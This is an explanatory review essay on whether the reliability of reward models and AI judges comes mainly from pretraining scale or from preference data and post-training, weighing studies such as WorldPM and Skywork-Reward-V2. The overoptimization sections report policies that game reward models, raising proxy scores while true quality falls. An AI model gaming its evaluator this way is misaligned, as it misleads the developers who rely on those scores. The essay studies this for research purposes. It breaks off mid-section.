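# Does the reliability of reward models and AI judges depend mainly on pretraining scale?

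## What AI evaluators are, and why a pause in training raises the question

Reward models and AI judges, together called *AI evaluators* here, are language models that rate the outputs of other language models. Given two answers to the same request, an evaluator indicates which is better. Developers use these ratings to train new models, choose among several drafts and grade finished systems, because human ratings are slow and expensive.

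AI evaluators' verdicts are useful but often wrong, and researchers disagree about what makes them more reliable. Reliability might come mainly from pretraining scale, meaning the parameters, text and computing power that go into the underlying model, or from the preference data and further training that developers add afterward. The answer matters for proposals to halt or cap AI training. If reliability depends mainly on pretraining scale, a halt to larger models would leave evaluators at about their present quality, but if it depends mainly on the later steps, they could keep improving during the halt.

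In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He thought people would soon be able to ask a successor model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate stand-in for human values. In a footnote, he offered to bet against anyone who doubted that near-future systems would distinguish valuable from non-valuable outcomes about as reliably as humans, "barring a pause that could slow down AI capabilities very soon".

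That proviso assumes that skill at judging outcomes depends on capabilities continuing to grow. Barnett took the prospect of a pause seriously in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, where he expected calls for AI regulation to intensify and listed extra time for safety research as a clear benefit of a pause. If his proviso is right, a pause would give researchers that time but hold back one of the tools they would want to use. He did not say whether he meant a halt to pretraining alone or to post-training as well, and the two would have quite different effects.

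Much of the reply to Barnett concerned something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he had never thought it hard for a very capable system to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, for him, was getting a system to act on it. That argument is about motives, and it can stay open while one asks the narrower question of how good the verdicts are and why. (What counts as "human values" when people disagree is a further dispute.)

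### How developers build a reward model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Any later change they make to its weights is post-training. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes three post-training steps. The developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers, trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and then ran reinforcement learning. In that last step, the fine-tuned model, called the *policy*, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

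Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) list a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta with 1 trillion training tokens. They fine-tuned it on 4.8 million tokens of selected conversations, roughly one two-hundred-thousandth as much. The average mark out of ten that GPT-4 gave its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA without fine-tuning got 2.61 from GPT-4, slightly less than the smaller model got before fine-tuning. The division between pretraining, which supplies knowledge, and post-training, which shapes how a model answers, is only rough, because fine-tuning the smaller model on 370 million tokens raised its MMLU score to 47.1. These figures are also for models that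 write answers, and models that judge answers may follow a different pattern.

A reward model is a pretrained model modified to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the network processes the prompt and response and a linear layer converts the resulting internal representation into the reward. The model is trained on preference data, which is collected by showing labelers a prompt with two or more responses and having them choose the one they prefer. Each record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

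Nobody tells the network what number a response deserves. It has to work out scores from comparisons alone, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for responses A and B. Suppose A gets 2.0 and B gets 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the formula gives A an 82% chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the response the labeler chose. If the labeler chose A, the penalty is 0.20. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.70, and training makes a larger adjustment, moving the two scores toward each other. Only the difference counts, so a reward of 12 means nothing by itself, and scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%.

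The formula also allows for inconsistent labelers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, divide the score difference by a noise scale. Doubling that scale lowers A's chance of being preferred from 82% to 68%. When they drew 300,000 labels at random from the formula, 33.6% differed from the labels that the scores alone would have given. Bradley-Terry thus makes the strong assumption that people share one scale of quality and disagree only because of noise.

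### How an AI judge differs

An AI judge keeps a language model's usual output layer and gives its verdict in text. In the simplest version, which *GRAM* (2025) describes alongside scalar reward models, the prompt contains an instruction, the request and both responses, and the model predicts a label token for the better response. Zheng and colleagues distinguish pairwise comparison from grading a single answer on a scale, and add a variant in which the judge also sees a reference solution. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) call these "Thinking" judges and the others "Answer-Only". When a judge supplies the training signal for a policy, the literature usually calls it a generative reward model.

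Scalar reward models take little compute to run, but as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, they don't explain why one response beat another. Judges can give reasons, though their verdicts are coarser and sometimes depend on irrelevant features of the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that judges asked for ratings often give the same rating to several of four candidate answers. The order of the answers can also change a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues presented pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a win only when the two verdicts agreed. Order doesn't affect a reward model that scores each response separately.

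A developer can create a judge by prompting an existing chat model, without collecting preference data to train it. Chat models have usually been through post-training, so the judge's accuracy usually reflects both phases rather than pretraining alone. Zheng and colleagues credit GPT-4's suitability as a judge partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### What "reliable" can mean

Papers use at least three different measurements, and an evaluator can do well on one and badly on another.

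*Static accuracy* is the share of a fixed set of labeled pairs on which the evaluator picks the labeled winner. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, counts a win whenever the evaluator gives the chosen response the higher reward, so random guessing would score 50%. The test is easy to run and repeat, but it is only as good as its labels, which may come from people, website votes or another model. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2% without changing its size. A larger model supplied the labels, so the gain is in agreement with that model.

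Agreement with human raters is how often the evaluator and a randomly chosen person pick the same winner. The natural comparison is how often two people do. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their expert raters 85% of the time on the first turn of a conversation, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those percentages exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, where chance is 33%.

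An AI judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If 80% of raters prefer A on every question, two raters drawn at random will agree 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's favorite will agree with a random rater 80% of the time. Beating human-human agreement therefore shows that a judge tracks the majority well, but it is little evidence that the majority is right.

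An evaluator's measured reliability also depends on the mix of pairs in the test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares two Gemma-4 models with human judges of argument quality, on pairs where each model gave a settled verdict. Where people were nearly split, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the argument humans preferred 55.0% of the time, and the 31-billion-parameter model did so 57.1% of the time. Where human preference was strongest, the figures were 93.3% and 95.0%. A benchmark full of easy pairs will make almost any evaluator look reliable and model size look unimportant.

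Another question is whether an evaluator stays reliable when a policy is optimized against it. A commenter on Barnett's post said the test that would count is whether the system's grasp of human preferences survives a large increase in optimization pressure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) had already reported this problem. Training a policy against a reward model at first produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimization people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model had not changed, but the policy had shifted to producing a kind of summary that the reward model scored incorrectly.

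### How researchers measure optimization pressure

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. As n grows, the search finds better responses, and also more responses that the evaluator scores too highly.

To gauge how strongly a policy has been optimized, researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the initial one. It is zero when both policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the old one seldom produced. For best-of-n, it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Four samples give 0.64 nats, 1,000 give about 6 and 60,000 give about 10, so the last sixtyfold increase in sampling adds only about four nats. In *Scaling Laws for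 Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning has a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

Tracking true quality throughout this process would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human raters. This *gold evaluator* was a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose scores were defined as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train weaker *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. The stretch beyond the peak is called *overoptimization*.

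Later studies keep this arrangement with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A gold evaluator also makes errors. The one that Raychev and colleagues trained on pairs of Reddit stories matched the readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and a proxy that copied it perfectly would make the same errors on the other 21%. Their gold evaluator, proxies and policies all came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so a blind spot common to the family would not show up in the results.

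### Parameters, tokens and compute

"Scale" can also refer to parameters, tokens or compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, and compute is the total arithmetic, which grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the larger one took nearly twice the compute with no extra text.

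Most studies of evaluators vary only one of these three, the number of parameters, and only within one model family. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture throughout, and Raychev and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some studies also vary the preference data. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues also combined different model sizes with different numbers of comparisons. But preference data belongs to post-training, and none of these studies set out to pretrain the same network on different amounts of text. Raychev and colleagues also warn that their models differ in more than parameter count, so their comparison does not fully isolate size. A finding that larger evaluators do better is therefore evidence about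 only one ingredient of pretraining scale. A legal cap would more likely limit compute, and developers could respond by training smaller models on more text.

There are three competing views on what determines the reliability of AI evaluators. The first is that it comes from the pretrained model, so a halt to larger pretraining runs would keep evaluators close to their present quality. The second is that it comes mostly from preference data, post-training and written reasoning, so evaluators built on existing models would keep improving during a halt. The third is that people disagree with one another too much for either source to improve evaluators much further, so a halt would make little difference to how well evaluators agree with human raters.

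## The case that reliability comes from the pretrained model

A preference label records which answer the labeler chose but not why. Suppose an answer about American elections loses because it gives the wrong number of presidential electors. The reward model receives both answers and a label showing that this one lost. It can learn to penalize such mistakes in general only if its internal representation of a text already differs depending on whether the number is right. That difference comes from pretraining on a great deal of writing about elections, and preference training then links it to the score.

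On this view, fine-tuning on preferences determines which of the distinctions a model learned in pretraining affect its scores. If the model learned the number of electors in pretraining, fine-tuning can train it to give wrong answers lower scores. Otherwise, it will score wrong answers as highly as right ones however carefully people label, unless they label answers to that very question.

Preference labels contain very little information compared with pretraining data, which makes the argument more persuasive. A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that appears in several studies below, has about 7,000 comparisons, so its labels hold less than a kilobyte. The labels on 15 million comparisons would fit in two megabytes, while pretraining routinely uses trillions of tokens. A kilobyte could be enough to pick out "accurate" or "on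 topic" from the distinctions a network already makes, but it could not teach a network organic chemistry. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) come close to this argument in *WorldPM*, concluding that preference modeling needs larger models to "elicit preferences for objective knowledge".

If reliability comes from the pretrained model, training on more preference comparisons should keep improving a large model on questions that require knowledge but do little for a small one. If small models catch up once they have enough comparisons, preference training must be supplying some of the ability.

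### Early scaling studies

In an early comparison of model size with data, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 1.8%. The researchers also took summaries written by people, swapped the roles of the people described, and checked whether the reward model preferred the original. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 92.9% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 97.2%, so the larger model made fewer than half as many errors. Spotting a swapped role takes reading comprehension, the sort of skill that proponents of this view attribute to pretraining.

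Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained seven language models on 400 billion tokens each. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Compute therefore increased with parameters, while the amount of text stayed fixed.

They then compared two ways of training a model to rank answers. In preference modeling, the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In imitation learning, it trains only on the good answers and ranks new ones by the probability it assigns them. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, preference modeling performed clearly better, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. On pass-or-fail tasks, such as judging whether a piece of code works, the two methods performed about equally well.

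The tie on code supports the selection argument. The imitation models were never trained on labeled failures, yet they separated working code from broken code about as well as the models that were. Askell and colleagues note that their code models had already seen a lot of similar Python before this fine-tuning. The labeled failures seem to have added little to the models' existing ability to tell working code from broken code.

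Askell and colleagues also tried training models on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on a smaller set. They called this stage preference model pretraining, but it comes after ordinary pretraining, so it counts as post-training here. When the final fine-tuning used 500 pairs, this stage helped models above roughly 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. This is what we would expect if reliability comes from the pretrained model, although the benefit to large models shrank when the final set grew to 5,000 pairs.

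Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same seven model sizes and about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of either added about as much as the previous one. The trend was more regular when they modeled helpfulness or harmlessness alone, and less regular on OpenAI's summarization data.

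Later work found that adding comparisons helped less consistently. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most datasets on most tasks, using more of the dataset did not improve accuracy. On RewardBench, it sometimes lowered accuracy.

Another result from Bai and colleagues closely fits the selection argument. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. To score far below 50%, a model has to detect the relevant difference and rank it backward, so the labels had set the direction of a distinction the model was already making. A large pretrained model is therefore not a reliable evaluator by itself, because the wrong labels can reverse its judgments. When Bai and colleagues trained on both kinds of data, larger models improved on both at once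 and depended less on the exact mixture.

The preference models' most striking error is harder to interpret. In one test pair, they strongly favored a fluent explanation of how American presidential elections work over the better answer, which admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The explanation claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are actually 538, and 270 is a majority.

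Bai and colleagues suspected that this failure occurred because researchers had written the false answer by hand, while the preference models had trained only on text that other models wrote. The crowdworkers who supplied the labels also weren't expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing dead links. A 52-billion-parameter model might have represented the right number and still learned from the labels to reward confident detail. Its output would look the same whether it couldn't detect the error or had never been trained to penalize it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the underlying model the factual question directly. Only an inability to detect the error would support the case for pretraining, because better labels could fix the other problem.

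### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, ran a much larger test. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. The reply with more net votes counted as the better one. Each model went through the roughly 30 billion tokens of data once. During training, the researchers measured the Bradley-Terry penalty on separate test pairs, where a lower penalty means better predictions.

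The results depended on what the test pairs required. *Adversarial* pairs contain an answer that looks good but includes a planted factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. On these, the penalty fell steadily with more data at all three model sizes. The smallest model's continued improvement counts against a strict version of the selection argument. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models' known tendency to favor attractive but wrong answers may come from too little training data.

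The best evidence in Wang and colleagues' study that pretraining sets the limit comes from *objective* pairs, which pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in coding, mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science or following instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including the science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. All three had trained on the same votes, so the difference must lie in the starting models.

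The *subjective* pairs are labeled with the preferences of website visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. On these pairs, more forum data did not help models of any size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. Part of the reason was style, because the forum training made the larger model less inclined to favor long answers, which some of the raters liked. After Wang and colleagues statistically removed the effects of length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on the human labels but still did slightly worse on GPT-4's. Extra training data still brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective questions depends less on scaling up preference data than on better ways of collecting and modeling preferences. Their study therefore supports the case for pretraining much more strongly on questions with right or wrong answers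 than on matters of preference.

The study also tested how well preferences transfer between subjects. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, against 84.4% for one trained on the whole site. The model can't have learned much about polite conversation or safe refusals from votes about mathematics, so it probably relied on a general ability to judge answers that it already had. The choice of forum still mattered a great deal. With 800,000 pairs per forum, the same starting model scored 69.0% when trained on Quora.

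One result suggests that preference training can change the distinctions a model draws, not just select among those it already has. After about 12.6 million preference pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a more general representation of preferences. But a loss curve can't show what changed inside the network, and a sudden drop in one run is weak evidence.

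A later part of the study offers the most useful comparison for separating the effects of model size and data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models without the forum stage, using one of two existing preference datasets: HelpSteer2, with 7,000 pairs, or a dataset from the RLHFlow project, with 800,000. The table gives accuracy after adjustment for style.

| Test | 7B model, 7,000 pairs | 7B model, 800,000 pairs | 72B model, 7,000 pairs | 72B model, 800,000 pairs |
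|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 62.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 70.7 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 87.8 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 57.7 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| Misleading answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | 63.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.1 |

The large model with 7,000 pairs beat the small model with 800,000 on general knowledge, but the small model scored several points higher on mathematics and code. More labels can evidently make up for a tenfold difference in parameters on some tasks, but they do so poorly on tasks that require factual knowledge.

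The larger model also gained more from the additional data. Moving to the bigger dataset raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4 points on general knowledge and 6 on mathematics, and the 72-billion-parameter model's by 9 and 15. These results roughly fit the selection argument, though the small model gained more than the strict form of the argument allows. The two datasets also differ in quality and subject matter, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the gains.

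### Different base models at the same size

Pretraining may matter for reasons other than its scale. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with about 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They used the same HelpSteer2 data for every model, searched for a suitable learning rate for each, and tested the results on RewardBench. To limit the effect of size, they sorted the models into three bands: under 3 billion parameters, 3 to 6 billion, and above 6 billion.

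Developers usually built reward models on one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which were the base for half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024. Within each size band, the best alternative beat the Llama-based reward model by 3% to 14% in relative terms, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families beat it consistently. The preference data was the same and the sizes were similar, so most of the improvement must have come from how developers had made the base models.

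General ability predicted much of the variation. Ahrabian and colleagues collected scores on 33 common benchmarks and found correlations of 0.8 or more between several of them and reward-model accuracy. The strongest predictor was ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. This fits the view that preference training draws on skills a model already has. But the 40 models differ twentyfold in size, and larger models tend to do better on both kinds of test, so some of the correlation probably reflects size. The benchmarks were also weak at picking out the very best base models, which is what a developer would want from them. (Researchers disagree about whether skill at producing answers goes with skill at judging them. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation and another that argued the two need not match.)

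Ahrabian and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted reward-model accuracy from these measures together. It kept five: two coding tests, a test of following instructions, a test involving toxic language, and the number of parameters. It gave no weight to the number of pretraining tokens. Tokens may still matter, because this kind of model drops predictors that overlap with others, and the benefit of more text would already appear in the benchmark scores. When the researchers added estimates of how familiar each model was with books, code, scientific papers and other sources, the average prediction error fell from 3.2 to 1.7 points. With only 40 models, this at best suggests that the mix of pretraining text matters apart from its amount.

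The starting model also seems to influence what an evaluator scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined which single words reward models scored highest during preference training. Early in training, "sonder" was near the top for a model built on Google's Gemma, and "imagination" was near the top for one built on Llama. Both words were still near the top at the end of training, thousands of steps later.

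These results show that "pretraining" and "pretraining scale" are different explanations. Even if an evaluator depends heavily on its base model, a developer can improve it without a larger base by choosing one with better data or better training. Developers could still do this under a cap on parameter counts. If a rule stopped all new pretraining, those using a mediocre base could still switch, but only to one that already exists.

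### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Within one model family and one training recipe, more parameters nearly always improve reliability. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models built on Qwen2.5 improved steadily from 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found the same for both reward models and AI judges from 0.5 to 14 billion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that gains on several of the harder mathematics tests continued up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models also use instructions better. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that adding guidance and worked examples to the judging prompt helped most models of 14 billion parameters or more, but not most smaller ones.

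A smaller reward model can outscore a larger one trained with a different recipe. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes reward models for code that scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model beat another project's 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 81.5, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat a third project's 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.2. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised CodeScaler's score by about 5 points, while the other two projects' models differed by 9 points despite being nearly the same size.

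Part of the apparent effect of the base model comes from its post-training. Ahrabian and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has several public post-trained versions. A reward model built on the raw pretrained network scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built on a version that Ai2 had fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2. After each of Ai2's next two training stages, the score fell, first to 81.6 and then to 80.2. All of these versions share the same pretraining, yet the best score is 15.5% higher than the raw network's in relative terms, slightly more than the largest gain from switching model families. All 40 models in the main comparison were chat models, so the differences between them include the effects of each developer's post-training.

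*Nemotron-Cascade* also found that newer models don't always make better bases. Reward models built on Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, did consistently worse than those built on Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's post-training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general human preferences. They did not test that explanation, but a change in pretraining alone seems unlikely to explain why the newer models did worse.

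Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, further complicates the comparison. Some of the small model's ability may come from compute spent on the larger one, which the small model's own parameter and token counts don't reflect. A study that compares finished models from different companies can't subtract this contribution, and it usually can't separate the amount of pretraining text from its quality. The early Anthropic models avoid some of these problems because the researchers trained all seven themselves on the same number of tokens. But because the token count didn't vary, their results can't show how more text would affect a model of fixed size.

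A design already used to study another question could separate the effect of more pretraining from the effect of more parameters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at points from 5 billion to 3,896 billion tokens into its pretraining. Training a reward model from each copy on identical comparisons would show how much the additional text and compute improved its reliability. A flat result would seriously weaken the claim that reliability depends on pretraining compute, while a steep rise would support it. Comparisons of different-sized models can't provide the same support, because the number of parameters changes too.

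*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) goes further and varies parameters and pretraining tokens separately. It fits a formula for a model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, but the models solve problems rather than evaluate answers. The formula describes how quickly scores rise at first, because the researchers lacked the compute to train every model until it stopped improving and couldn't estimate the highest scores well. A similar study of reward models would need much longer runs to test the selection argument, which is about how high scores can eventually go.

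## The case that data and post-training do most of the work

Pretraining may be necessary for a good evaluator but not be what limits today's evaluators. Even if preference training only selects among distinctions the network has already learned, training on careless labels will select the wrong ones, and a network that could have told a sound proof from a polished but wrong one will learn to reward polish. On this view, current networks have learned more useful distinctions than preference training on any dataset has yet brought into use, and developers can get more reliable evaluators by fixing the labels and the training recipe.

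If reliability depends mainly on data and post-training, changing the labels while keeping the base model fixed should change accuracy about as much as a large change in model size does. A small model trained on good labels should also beat a much larger model trained on poor ones.

### Relabeling 40 million comparisons

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Skywork observed that open reward models had stopped improving. Among the 20 best on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Other teams had tried to improve one 27-billion-parameter model by changing its loss function, but every variant had a lower average score than the original across a wider set of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suspected that the data was the problem. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to work out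 which labels to trust. Language models had written prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs.

In the first stage, language models described each pair, noting the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how contested the preference was likely to be and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then checked the labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult leading chatbots but had to make the final judgment themselves. Fewer than 20 annotators together checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000 pairs. Each pair cost between 10 and 70 cents.

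These human-checked pairs then guided AI judges in labeling more pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs the judges had labeled and tested it on the human-checked ones. For every test pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For every pair it got right, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A correct prediction at 60% confidence brought in four new pairs, and one at 95% brought in one, so the new data concentrated where the reward model was weak. Several large language models labeled the new pairs by repeated voting, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds.

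In the second stage, no person labeled anything. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. One filter kept a pair if its existing label matched the preference of this model and of either the best first-stage reward model or the judges. To save money, they sent a pair to the judges only when the best first-stage model's preference didn't match the label. The process left 26 million pairs. In a sample check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

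The researchers trained eight reward models on the result, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares some of them with an earlier Skywork model on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base and with INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that had been the best open reward model on average.

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | Questions with checkable answers |
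|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 |

INF-ORM was trained on data related to Skywork's earlier set, so the first two rows give a rough idea of how much size helped with the old labels. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added about 5 points, while new data at 8 billion parameters added almost 17. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM on average and on five of the seven benchmarks.

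Size still mattered a great deal once the labels were better. On the same 26 million pairs, Llama models gained 13.5 points going from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models gained 8.4 going from 0.6 to 8 billion. The two 8-billion-parameter models finished 6.5 points apart, though they were trained on the same preference data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger bases bring greater gains, but they trained no 70-billion-parameter model on the new pairs, citing training cost and practicality. Such a model might well have beaten everything in the table.

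The pattern across subjects partly supports the case for pretraining. RewardBench 2 mostly asks an evaluator to pick the best of four answers. On its factual questions, the Qwen3 models rose from 58.2 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.8 at 8 billion, while on its mathematics questions they rose only from 71.6 to 77.0. Twenty-six million comparisons evidently did not make up for the smallest model's lack of knowledge. (The category that tests how evaluators handle several equally good answers improved even more with size, so knowledge isn't the whole story.)

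But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also scored 76.6 on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is incorrect. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 67.5 on those questions at its highest setting, though it scored 86.2 on JudgeBench as a whole, compared with the Llama model's 80.0. An 8-billion-parameter model can judge factual answers much better than one would expect from its size.

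### Separating quantity from quality

The gains might have come from the size of the dataset alone, which is 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues tested this with an early version that held 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on the pairs gathered in successive rounds of the first stage, treating the labels in different ways. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Treatment of the labels | At the start | After eight rounds |
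|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs with their original labels didn't produce a better model than the small starting set had. But 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform INF-ORM. The researchers also trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4, and the combined one averaged 68.9.

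The last row of the table shows that restoring the pairs the filters had rejected, with the winner and loser swapped, adds 4 points. A large share of those public labels must have been backward. This fits the selection argument, though Liu and colleagues caution that they did not check the reversed pairs closely and that some may be noise.

In the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. A separate test varied the information and tools available to annotators. Their labels added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had a written description of each pair, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Most of the benefit came from slow checking with tools, and little came from first impressions.

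Some of the improvement may come from training data that resembles the benchmarks. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, and about three quarters of the data fell into each of these easier categories. Liu and colleagues note that benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner. They removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, which guards against memorized questions, but the training data and the benchmarks may still both favor easy cases. On a private set of human judgments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed 71.0% of the time, although it had beaten GPT-4o by almost 5 points on the seven public benchmarks.

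### Reward models without labelers

If public labels are this poor, a developer might try doing without them. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made preference pairs from ordinary web pages about mathematics. The team cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 as the prompt. The remaining 1,024 tokens were the chosen response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch were the rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages supplied 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons without labels from people or models.

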